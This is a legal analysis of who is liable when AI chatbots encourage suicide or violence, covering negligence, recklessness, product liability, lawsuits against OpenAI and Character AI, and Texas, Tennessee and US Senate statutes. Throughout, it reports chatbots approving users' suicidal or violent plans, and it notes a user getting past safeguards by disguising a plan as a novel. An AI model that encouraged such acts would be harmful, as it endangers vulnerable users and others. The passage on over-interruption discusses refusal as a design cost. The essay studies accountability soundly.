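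Under this view, the law could also reward companies for replacing the only people who could have a guilty mind with machines. Suppose a firm pays people to chat with lonely subscribers, and one of them urges a subscriber to attack his landlord. The employee may be an accessory, and at the employee's trial the firm would have to explain what it had told him to say. If the firm replaces its staff with a chatbot that produces the same messages, its wage bill falls and the chance of anyone being convicted of encouragement almost disappears.

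This objection is strong against letting firms escape all liability. It is weaker against acquitting them of encouragement, because a firm that must pay for the harm its chatbot causes saves less by dismissing its staff. A negligence claim, like the one in the *Air Canada* case, would not depend on anyone's intention.

Krook says that a crime for which nobody is liable is unjust to the victim, and that without liability there is no deterrent. Krook is right about deterrence, although a fine or a civil claim can also deter a company. But victims are not owed a conviction regardless of the evidence, and convicting an engineer who had no idea what the model would say would not give them justice. They do have a strong claim to know what the chatbot told the user, whether the company had seen similar replies before, and what it has done since. A company does not meet that claim by saying only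 that no one intended the words.

### What can lapse and what can remain

People who say that responsibility lapses may be talking about any of four things:

- the label of encourager, which says that someone urged another person on;
- criminal liability of any kind;
- civil liability, usually to pay compensation;
- the duty to explain what happened and repair what can be repaired.

Suppose a private clinic in England runs a chatbot for patients waiting for treatment. Tests show that it occasionally agrees with patients who say nobody would miss them. The manager means to have it fixed, but winter is busy and he puts it off until spring. In February a patient called Ruth tells the chatbot she is thinking of ending her life, and it replies with approval. She attempts suicide and survives.

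Nobody at the clinic encouraged Ruth in the sense that the *Suicide Act 1961* requires. The manager wanted his patients to get better, and he was not virtually certain that the chatbot would embolden any of them. He therefore did not encourage suicide, and the argument that opened this section is right about him.

The clinic might still have committed a crime. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must protect people affected by its business from risks to their health and safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent or actual harm. In 2021 a court fined an NHS trust in Essex £1.5 million under this Act for failing to deal with known suicide risks on its wards. A chatbot's replies are a less familiar kind of risk, and a court might hesitate to treat them in the same way as a badly designed ward. But the clinic had found the danger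 in its own tests and could have switched the chatbot off.

Ruth could also sue. A clinic owes its patients reasonable care, and leaving a known fault in place all winter would be hard to defend. She might still lose, because she would have to prove that the reply contributed to what she did, which may be difficult if she had been suicidal for months.

Even then, the clinic would owe her an explanation. English healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients when certain serious things go wrong with their care, and to apologise. If Ruth's case qualified, the clinic would have to do both, whether or not she could win compensation. It should also preserve the conversation, fix the chatbot and check whether other patients received similar replies.

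If a companion app had sent Ruth the same words, the company behind it might owe her much less in law, because it is not a healthcare provider and the duty of candour does not apply to it. Its moral duty to explain seems just as strong. Only the company has the records, and until it examines them, neither Ruth nor a court can tell whether the reply was a misfortune or the result of something its staff had known about for months.

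## Recklessness and negligence in place of intention

If Ruth sued the clinic, its manager's good intentions would not help him much. Her lawyers would ask when he learned of the fault, how long a repair would have taken, and whether he could have switched the chatbot off in the meantime. Lawyers can usually find such answers in a company's records, because the questions concern decisions that people made before the harmful reply. If the law required recklessness or negligence instead of intention, a court could use the answers to decide who is liable.

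### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, make the general case for this change. Like others who worry about firms replacing staff with chatbots, they think nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using software instead of a person. They borrow their solution from areas of law where judges no longer try to determine what people were thinking. For example, a careless driver can't defend himself by proving he did his best.

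One proposal gives courts two options. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program, even where a human speaker would be liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

The presumption of intention works badly for encouragement. If a court presumed that Owen's chatbot intended every foreseeable result of "yes, you can do it", the chatbot would have intended to embolden a burglar, and its developer might become an accessory to burglary. In *Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson refused to treat even actual foresight as intention. A duty of reasonable care avoids the problem because it does not depend on what anyone intended.

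Ayres and Balkin would judge a company more strictly for its software's words than the law judges a person for his own, because they think the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a man who had sent frightening messages to a singer could be convicted of making threats only if he was at least reckless about how she would take them. The court feared that people would otherwise hold back lawful speech to avoid prosecution. A program has no such freedom to lose and does not censor itself out of fear. The law excuses Dev, who said something kind to Owen while watching football, partly because friends should not have to weigh every kind word, and that reason does not apply to a company's product.

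Ayres and Balkin work out the details for defamation and copyright, not for encouragement. When a model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product instead of a careless journalist. The designers should choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, fix new problems as they appear, and warn users. They must also expect foreseeable misuse. If one company trains the model, a second tunes it and a third offers it to the public, each owes a duty suited to its part. Most of this transfers easily to encouragement. The important difference is that encouragement does its harm through what the user decides to do, whereas a false accusation injures someone who took no part in the conversation.

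Other scholars would keep the intention requirement and extend it to AI systems. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They apply these factors to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. This approach would keep the name of the wrong, but it may not help many families, because a model that emboldens people only as a side effect of pleasing them does not intend to embolden them, even under the functional definitions of intention.

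### The conviction of Michelle Carter

Massachusetts prosecutors won a manslaughter conviction against Michelle Carter for encouraging Conrad Roy to kill himself, without having to prove purpose. The two met in 2012 and conducted their relationship mostly by text and telephone. Roy had attempted suicide several times. According to VanHofwegen's *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a case summary for law students, Carter at first urged him to get help and to come with her to a treatment centre. By July 2014, when she was seventeen and he was eighteen, she was pressing him to carry out his plan and reproaching him for delaying.

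Roy became frightened during the final attempt and stopped. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to continue, and he died. She did not call for help. Hall Approved's *Commonwealth v. Carter*, which reproduces the court's 2016 opinion, records that she erased some of their messages and told a friend she could easily have stopped him or called the police.

Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death. Connors (2019) notes that this rule is more than seventy years old. The leading case is *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), about a fire that killed nearly 500 people in a Boston nightclub with locked emergency exits. The owner was in hospital that night and wished his customers no harm, but the court upheld his conviction. In Massachusetts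 a defendant is reckless if he recognised a grave danger, or if an ordinary person in his position would have recognised it. The second test doesn't require the defendant to be aware of the danger, so it covers what most lawyers elsewhere would call gross negligence.

In 2016, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the state's highest court, held that the evidence justified a trial. Its later decision in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) restates that ruling as finding probable cause to believe that the "coercive quality" of Carter's words had overwhelmed whatever willpower Roy had left, and that he would not have died without her pressure. A judge sitting without a jury convicted her in 2017. He based the conviction on what she told Roy to do after he stopped, and on her failure to get help once she had put him in danger. He did not rely on the weeks of text messages, because he thought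 Roy had broken the chain of events when he stopped.

Massachusetts's high court upheld Carter's conviction in 2019, rejecting her argument that it punished her for speech. Lexipol's *Commonwealth v. Carter, 115 N.E.3d 559 (Mass. 2019)* quotes the judges as saying they were "not punishing words alone" but reckless or wanton words that caused a death. Minnesota's high court had struck down a ban on encouraging suicide in 2014, but that ban was aimed at speech, while manslaughter law covers causing a death by any means.

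Critics call this reasoning circular because only the speech made Carter's conduct criminal, so saying that the speech formed part of a crime assumes the answer. They also object that "overwhelming" someone's will is a metaphor, and no witness can measure how much will a person had left. The evidence also had a weakness, since nobody recorded the last call and the proof of what Carter said came from a message she sent to a friend about two months later.

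The charge against Carter required only recklessness, but she told Roy to go on with an attempt she knew he had begun, and an English jury could have convicted her of intentionally encouraging suicide. Her case therefore provides little guidance on speakers who are merely careless.

### Applying recklessness to a company

The nightclub owner in *Welansky* is a better analogy for a developer than Carter. He didn't know which customers would be in the building or when a fire would start, and a fire was unlikely on any one night. But he controlled the exits, and the danger of locking them was obvious. The managers who read their researchers' report about violent users and released the model anyway were in much the same position. They could even be reckless in the stricter sense because, like the man in Kadish's argument who hands over his rifle, they were aware of the risk.

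The requirement of coercion in *Carter* is much harder to apply. A sycophantic model usually goes along with what the user already wants, and agreeing with someone doesn't overpower him. Months of isolation and flattery might overpower a lonely teenager, but a prosecutor would have to prove that they did. But in October 2026 the father of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT led the boy, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him death was freedom. If that were proved, ChatGPT would have led the conversation, as Carter did.

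Carter's failure to call for help is easier to compare to a chatbot provider's conduct. Although no employee takes part in the conversation, the provider can design its software to interrupt the conversation or alert a person. The provider also has the transcript, so a court would not have to reconstruct the decisive words from a message to a friend, as in Carter's case.

English prosecutors would probably use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. It makes an organisation guilty if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death and the way its senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of the breach. The offence doesn't require intention from any manager. Causation would be the main obstacle. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a drug supplier had not caused the death of a man who freely chose to inject himself. A company could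 make the same argument about a competent adult whom its chatbot had encouraged, but the argument would be weaker for a child or someone who was psychotic.

These obstacles would matter less if legislators created a separate offence of recklessly encouraging suicide. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would do this for chatbots.

### Duty and careless encouragement

Most disputes about chatbots have gone to civil courts, where the usual claim is negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

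California's courts have imposed liability for careless encouragement since at least 1975. In *Weirum v. RKO General*, a Los Angeles radio station had a disc jockey drive around the city and offered cash to the first listener who found him. Two teenagers raced to reach him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The station had only wanted an exciting programme, but the state supreme court upheld a verdict against it because the broadcasts had predictably encouraged young drivers to race. The court dismissed the free-speech defence in a few lines.

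Thirteen years later, in *McCollum v. CBS*, a California appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a nineteen-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and had not been urging any particular listener to do anything, whereas the disc jockey was urging his audience on during the race. A chatbot is more like the disc jockey, and it addresses its audience even more directly than he did because it replies to one person about that person's own plan.

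The distinction matters in the best-known American case. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character AI. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and others in a federal court in Florida. According to the slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company asked for dismissal, comparing her claim to unsuccessful suits over music, films and video games and denying that it owed any legal duty. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the negligence claim continue, reasoning that by releasing the app the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, so carelessness was easier to plead than intention in this case.

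A duty not to encourage harm is different from a duty to rescue someone. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's supreme court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional, partly because such a duty might deter people from offering help. OpenAI made a related argument in November 2026, in suits over the mass shooting in British Columbia. It denied having the duty that psychotherapists have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). OpenAI may well be right about that, but *Nally* mainly protects a counsellor who failed to do enough, and extending that protection to one who told a client to go ahead would be a large step.

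### Foreseeability, causation and the user's own act

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the service. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for users his age and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

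A claimant only has to show that the company should have foreseen harm of that general kind, not that it foresaw the particular conversation. A forbidden use can still be foreseeable, and companies often forbid things because they expect people to do them. The Raines would still have to prove what OpenAI should have known in early 2025. Researchers had described sycophancy by then, but OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning came six months after Adam's death, so it is better evidence in later cases.

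A negligence claim requires more proof of causation than the English law of encouragement does, because the person suing must prove that the carelessness contributed to the harm. In California, it must have been a substantial factor, meaning more than a trivial one. OpenAI says that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines can point to what they say months of messages contained. A jury that believed both accounts would have to decide what Adam would have done without the approving replies if the rest of the conversation had stayed the same.

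Moving from intention to negligence makes the mental element easier to prove but causation harder to prove. A company whose chatbot urged on a man who had already firmly made up his mind might owe no damages, although a human friend who said the same words intending to encourage him would be guilty in England.

Courts used to hold that a suicide was the dead person's independent act, which ended the responsibility of anyone whose carelessness had come before it, but they have since made large exceptions. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a machine injured a factory worker through his employer's fault. He became severely depressed and took his own life almost six years later, and the House of Lords held the employer liable for his death. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner of sound mind died by suicide in a police cell. The Lords thought it made no sense for the police to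 use the act they had a duty to prevent as a defence, but halved the damages because the prisoner shared responsibility.

Those cases suggest that if a chatbot provider owed a duty to guard against encouraging suicide, it could not rely on the suicide alone as a defence. However, the police in *Reeves* had the man in custody and knew he was a suicide risk. A provider does not have that control over a user and usually does not know that the user is at risk. A court might treat the provider more like the police if its own systems had flagged the user.

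When a user attacks somebody else, the company can blame the user. OpenAI did so in October 2026, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. This argument fits the replies that supplied facts better than it would fit a reply that urged the gunman on.

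### A classifier and the cost of interruption

Breach is usually the central dispute, because nobody can make a model that never says anything harmful. Judge Learned Hand, who insisted on purpose in *Peoni*, wrote the best-known American formula for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Someone is careless if he omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

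$$B<P\times L$$

Suppose a companion app has a million weekly users, 1,500 of whom are at risk of suicide. Each week, the model sends a reply that encourages suicide to one in 50 of them, or 30 people. The company could add a classifier, a second program that reads each conversation and ends it with a helpline number when it detects danger. But some people at risk use the app because they can't face talking to anyone else. Suppose one in 25 people at risk stops talking about their troubles altogether after the classifier cuts off a conversation that would have done no harm.

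The table shows what would happen in a week at three settings. All the rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the classifier is equally likely to catch any person at risk, whatever the model was about to output.

| Setting | At risk and interrupted | At risk and missed | Not at risk but interrupted | Encouraging replies prevented | At risk and stop talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 70%, false alarms 0.1%) | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 21 | 41 |
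| Medium (catches 90%, false alarms 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 27 | 53 |
| High (catches 97%, false alarms 5%) | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 29 | 57 |

At the medium setting, the classifier prevents 27 of the 30 encouraging replies, but about seven in eight interruptions reach someone who was never at risk, because a 1 percent false-alarm rate applied to 998,500 people produces about 10,000 false alarms. The classifier also drives away about two people at risk for every encouraging reply it prevents.

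Let *h* be the harm of an encouraging reply, *d* the harm done when a person at risk stops talking, and *a* the annoyance of a needless interruption. On Hand's formula, the company should install the classifier at the medium setting if

$$53d+9{,}985a<27h$$

If driving someone away is as harmful as encouraging him, the inequality fails at every setting, so the classifier does more harm than good. If an encouraging reply is ten times worse than driving him away, the right-hand side is 270*d*, and the medium setting is justified as long as a needless interruption is less than about 1/46 as bad as driving away a person at risk, which most people would probably accept.

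This doesn't show that the company should choose the medium setting over the low one. Moving from low to medium prevents six more encouraging replies a week, but it drives away 12 more people at risk and interrupts almost 9,000 others. On the same assumption, the change is worthwhile only if driving someone away is more than about 190 times as bad as a needless interruption. A jury could find that leaving out the classifier was careless and still think reasonable companies might disagree about how sensitive to make it.

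The company could also have the classifier respond to an alarm by handing the conversation to a slower, more careful version of the model instead of ending it. That version would give the helpline number and keep talking. If only one in 250 of those at risk then stopped talking, the medium setting would drive away about five people a week instead of 53, and a false alarm would hardly bother anyone. Ending the conversation might then itself be careless, because a better precaution was available.

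Real companies would have to measure these rates, and a company that never tried would have trouble persuading a jury that it had weighed the consequences. The main problem may be how a company responds to signs of danger rather than whether it detects them. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations were still going on. If that is true, the dispute in their case is over what OpenAI did in response to those flags.

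### Defective products and missing warnings

Claimants often also argue that the chatbot is a defective product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if nobody in particular was careless. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, which is close to a negligence test. In the classifier example, the alternative design would be the one that continues the conversation.

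An older dispute is whether words can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check those ideas. The court suggested that software that failed to do what it was designed for might be treated differently.

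Conway drew a similar line in Garcia's case. She treated Character AI as a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app, but not as far as they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that the output was speech. Tech Justice Law, a group whose lawyers represented Garcia, overstates the ruling when it says it established that the model is a product and that its outputs are not protected speech.

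Encouragement is hard to place on either side of Conway's line. The words harm the user through what they express, but they are approving because of how the developer trained the model. If lawyers base a complaint on one terrible sentence, it looks like a complaint about ideas. They will do better if they attack the training that rewarded approval, the memory that kept the user attached, and the lack of any interruption.

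National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service, not a product. Even if a court agreed, a suit might still continue. In the litigation over children's use of social media, a California state court ruled that the platforms were not products but allowed a negligence claim to continue, and held that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred it.

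A manufacturer must also warn of dangers that users would not expect. People may know that chatbots make mistakes but not that they tend to agree with users. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the parents of a lonely teenager would want to know that. A warning helps a person already in crisis much less. Chail went to Windsor even though Sarai had told him that it was entirely a robot. Ayres and Balkin rightly say that a warning does not excuse careless design.

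The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles part of the dispute by expressly treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Injured people do not have to prove fault, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduced in an update or failed to fix with one.

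But the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so the European courts may face the same question as Conway. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though one of its columns wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider will no doubt compare its chatbot's reply to the column. The claimant can answer that the chatbot, unlike the newspaper, was designed to compose new advice for each reader.

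### The suits against OpenAI

Garcia's case never reached a trial that could have tested these arguments. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

The Raines' suit is one of a large group. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or otherwise harmed users psychologically. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit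 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The reported rulings are about procedure, including one in a related federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case because the state cases would not resolve all its claims. He did not decide whether any of the claims was sound.

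Four of the original twelve suits make a negligence claim that depends on intention. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that they rely on "negligence per se", under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness, and that they cite California's ban on encouraging suicide. That statute applies only to someone who "deliberately" aids, advises or encourages a suicide. To prove a breach of it, the families would have to prove deliberate encouragement, which ordinary negligence does not require. They may have included the negligence per se claim because it describes the wrong they think OpenAI committed.

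State governments have also sued under consumer law. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Juries may be receptive to arguments about design. In March, state-court juries in New Mexico and California found large social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

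### Objections to judging developers by their care

One objection is that negligence misnames the wrong. A family that believes a chatbot talked their son into suicide may feel insulted by a judgment that its maker fell short of industry practice, as if the case were about an ordinary product defect. But the judgment describes the company's conduct rather than the chatbot's words, and if the company's managers were careless and did not want anyone to die, then carelessness is what they did wrong. The law can still recognise that their carelessness produced encouragement, by treating encouragement as a particularly serious kind of harm when assessing damages or by naming it in a new offence.

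The worry about distress is harder to answer. A developer that fears lawsuits can make its model end every conversation that mentions death, so that a person who has finally managed to say something gets a helpline number and no further reply. In principle negligence law counts this harm, as the classifier example does, but it is less likely to reach court than the harm from an approving reply. A family that finds such a reply can show a jury the transcript, while a family whose daughter gave up after being cut off may never learn that this mattered, and could hardly prove it. Companies will therefore tend to interrupt conversations too often.

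Ayres and Balkin's proposal for copyright suggests a partial remedy. They would give a company a defence if it had taken a set of reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringing output, even if some still got through. A similar defence for encouragement could require a provider to measure both how many harmful replies its safeguards stop and how many people they drive away. The requirements would have to be demanding, or companies would document compliance without changing the model.

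Free speech raises a different difficulty. Liability can intimidate the people who decide what a model may discuss, even though Ayres and Balkin are right that it can't intimidate the software itself. A cautious company might stop its model from talking about assisted dying, writing a murderer's monologue or admitting that some lives are very hard, and its users would lose conversations they valued. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests don't change the standard, since nobody protects a malicious libel just because readers wanted to see it. But a malicious libeller is already subjectively at fault, so the example doesn't show that listeners lose nothing when liability extends to speech whose author neither intended nor foresaw harm.

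A better reply is to keep the duty narrow. Reasonable care requires much more when a user says he will act tonight than when he asks for a monologue. A rule limited to replies that express approval after a user discloses a plan would leave most discussion of dark subjects alone. It would not remove the chilling effect, because a user can disguise his plan as a novel, so companies will always be wary of requests for help with fiction.

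Others think negligence is too lenient for a founder who builds a character to urge attacks on a group he hates. He has done something worse than fall below a standard of care, and damages alone would understate it. But negligence could supplement the existing offences, so he could face a civil claim as well as a prosecution.

The company that keeps a flattering model because it sells subscriptions is a harder case, because it lacks the founder's purpose and may treat compensation as a running cost if the subscriptions bring in more. American civil law partly addresses this with punitive damages, which are meant to punish. California allows them where a defendant acted despicably and in conscious disregard of other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), the state's appeal court upheld a punitive award of $3.5 million against Ford over the Pinto, whose fuel tank the company knew to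 be vulnerable in rear-end collisions. Managers who had read a report that their model was emboldening violent users, and had turned down an inexpensive fix, would face a similar argument. Their insurer could not pay the award, because California does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

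## Laws written for AI systems that encourage harm

In the negligence cases, lawyers apply rules that judges developed for barges, nightclubs and radio stations. Since 2024 legislators have also written rules for AI, several of which cover systems that encourage suicide or violence. These rules differ most in the state of mind they require. Texas requires an aim to encourage harm, a Tennessee bill would have required knowledge, and a US Senate bill would require only recklessness. The European Union's rules depend partly on a system's effects, while California requires precautions regardless of intent.

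These rules can be tested well on the three imaginary companies whose companion apps called a user's planned attack brave. The malicious founder built his character to urge attacks. The subscription company knew that its model gave approving replies to violent plans, and released it anyway to keep people talking. The careful company tested and monitored its model, but the user got past its safeguards by presenting his plan as the plot of a novel.

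### Texas and the aim to encourage

Section 552.052 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The grammar is odd, since a manner cannot aim at anything. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* was clearer as first filed. That version barred systems "intentionally developed or deployed" to encourage these acts, so the intention plainly belonged to the people who built or ran them. The enacted section presumably means the same, because its subject is "a person". A lawyer could argue that the system's own functional intention is enough, but a court would have to read the words unusually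 broadly to hold a company liable for an aim that none of its staff shared.

Those people must intend the encouragement. The section does not require them to want anyone to go through with the act, so it is closer to *Jogee* than to *Peoni*. It also does not require anyone to have acted on the encouragement, although the state cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. But "intentionally aims" seems to exclude oblique intention. A company has not aimed to encourage somebody if it is virtually certain its chatbot will do so but would much rather it didn't.

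Two details help the state. Some other sections of the chapter apply only if the forbidden intent was a person's "sole intent", but this section doesn't require that, so it covers a founder who wanted both attacks and profits. The legislature also specified in the section on discrimination that unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. The section on encouragement has no similar limit, which may make it easier to offer a long record of encouraging replies as evidence of a company's intent.

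Only the state's attorney general can enforce the chapter in court, and families cannot sue under it. He must give a company 60 days' notice, and he cannot sue if by then it has cured the violation, documented the cure and changed its policies. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. A cure period makes sense for a company that has forgotten to publish a notice, but less so for one that has deliberately set out to encourage suicide. The malicious founder could apparently avoid any penalty by rewriting his prompt on the fifty-ninth day and submitting the required paperwork, unless a court decided that his violation was incurable, a term the chapter does not define.

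A company also has a defence if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, which should protect a role-play service whose user wrote an extremist character. Another defence covers a company that discovers a violation through its own testing. The chapter presumes that companies have taken reasonable care, although carelessness alone would not violate this section.

*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported in June that the state had sued nobody under the new law and imposed no penalties. On 23 October Ken Paxton, the attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office's press release, reprinted as The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), alleges that "vulnerable people have been encouraged into suicide". But Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*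 describes claims under two other statutes, one on deceptive trade practices and one on parental consent and controls. Paxton can win those claims without proving that OpenAI aimed to encourage anyone.

Paxton may simply have used the kind of law he knows. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that in the past year he has sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox under consumer protection laws. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* adds that his allegations against OpenAI are still untested. Even so, Texas has the most direct ban on AI that encourages suicide, and as far as these reports show, its main case about encouragement does not rely on that ban.

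### Tennessee and knowing training

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493*, as introduced in December 2025, would have made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" encourage or otherwise support suicide or criminal homicide. Second-degree murder is also a Class A felony in Tennessee. An injured person could also have sued for actual damages or a fixed $150,000, and a court could have ordered the company to shut the system down until it was retrained.

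The bill did not become law in that form. LegiList's *SB 1493* records that on 23 April 2026 the House replaced its text with an instruction to study AI, and the Senate agreed the same day. The study became law in May as Public Chapter 1066, and FastDemocracy gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the report. Some legislative trackers wrongly list the felony as enacted.

The bill's original wording raises a problem for any law based on knowledge. Encouraging replies are usually an unwanted by-product of training for something else, such as users' approval. In Tennessee, a person acts knowingly with respect to a result if he is aware that his conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. But the bill prohibited training a system *to* encourage suicide, and "to" normally introduces a purpose. Someone who rewards a guard dog for barking, knowing that this also makes it more likely to bite, has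 not, in the ordinary sense, trained it to bite. On this reading, the bill required a mental state very close to purpose, and the word "knowingly" added little.

A prosecutor might instead argue that a developer need only know that the finished model will sometimes encourage suicide. Any company with millions of users could then be guilty, however careful it was, because nobody knows how to train such replies out of a model completely. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, the state commission carrying out the study, describes the bill even more broadly, as applying to training that "might cause" such harms. It also acknowledges that developers "don't always know precisely how a chatbot might respond". A conviction for such a serious felony should not depend on which of these readings a judge prefers.

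A more reasonable reading falls between these two. A company could be said to knowingly train its model to encourage suicide if its staff have seen that highly rated examples in the training data express approval of suicidal plans and have left those examples in, even if the company does not want the result. This would distinguish it from a company that learns only afterwards that a general preference for warmth has had the same effect.

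Another difficulty is that the clause applied to training a model, not to releasing it or keeping it in service. The subscription company's managers read their researchers' report after the model had been trained, so releasing it would not have been an offence, but training the next version in the same way might have been.

The careful company runs a companion app, so the bill would have made it as guilty as the malicious founder anyway. The bill also made it a Class A felony to train AI to provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. Companies do those things on purpose, so proving knowledge would be easy. Because the bill punished training AI to give emotional support as severely as training it to encourage homicide, it could not do much to separate blameworthy developers from others.

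Another Tennessee bill had no state-of-mind requirement. According to TACIR, it would originally have prohibited operators from offering minors any chatbot that could encourage them to harm themselves or others. "Could" is an extremely strict standard for chatbots because they choose their words partly at random. Legislators turned that bill into a study too. The only chatbot bill Tennessee passed in 2026 without turning it into a study bars chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

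### Recklessness in the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a federal bill sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, comes closest to replacing intention with recklessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, Roll Call reported. The committee also rewrote the bill and raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000. Some accounts describe the older text, including K-12 Dive's, which gives the lower fine.

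The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions of the offence. In each, a company commits the offence only if it acts "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" its chatbot behaves in a prohibited way. The rest of the offence changed considerably.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As amended, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
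| What the company does | Designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Makes a chatbot publicly available |
| What the chatbot does | "encourages, promotes, or coerces" | "solicits, induces, or coerces" |
| Whom the offence protects | Anyone | Minors |
| Harms | Suicide, self-injury, imminent physical or sexual violence | The same, if the violence is unlawful, and homicide |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

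In both versions the mental element concerns the chatbot's behaviour, not a particular user's plan. This avoids much of the difficulty with statistical knowledge. Prosecutors would have to show what the company knew about its product, or what risk it chose to ignore, and internal test results are the obvious evidence of that. They would not have to show that anyone at the company had heard of the user or wanted him to do anything.

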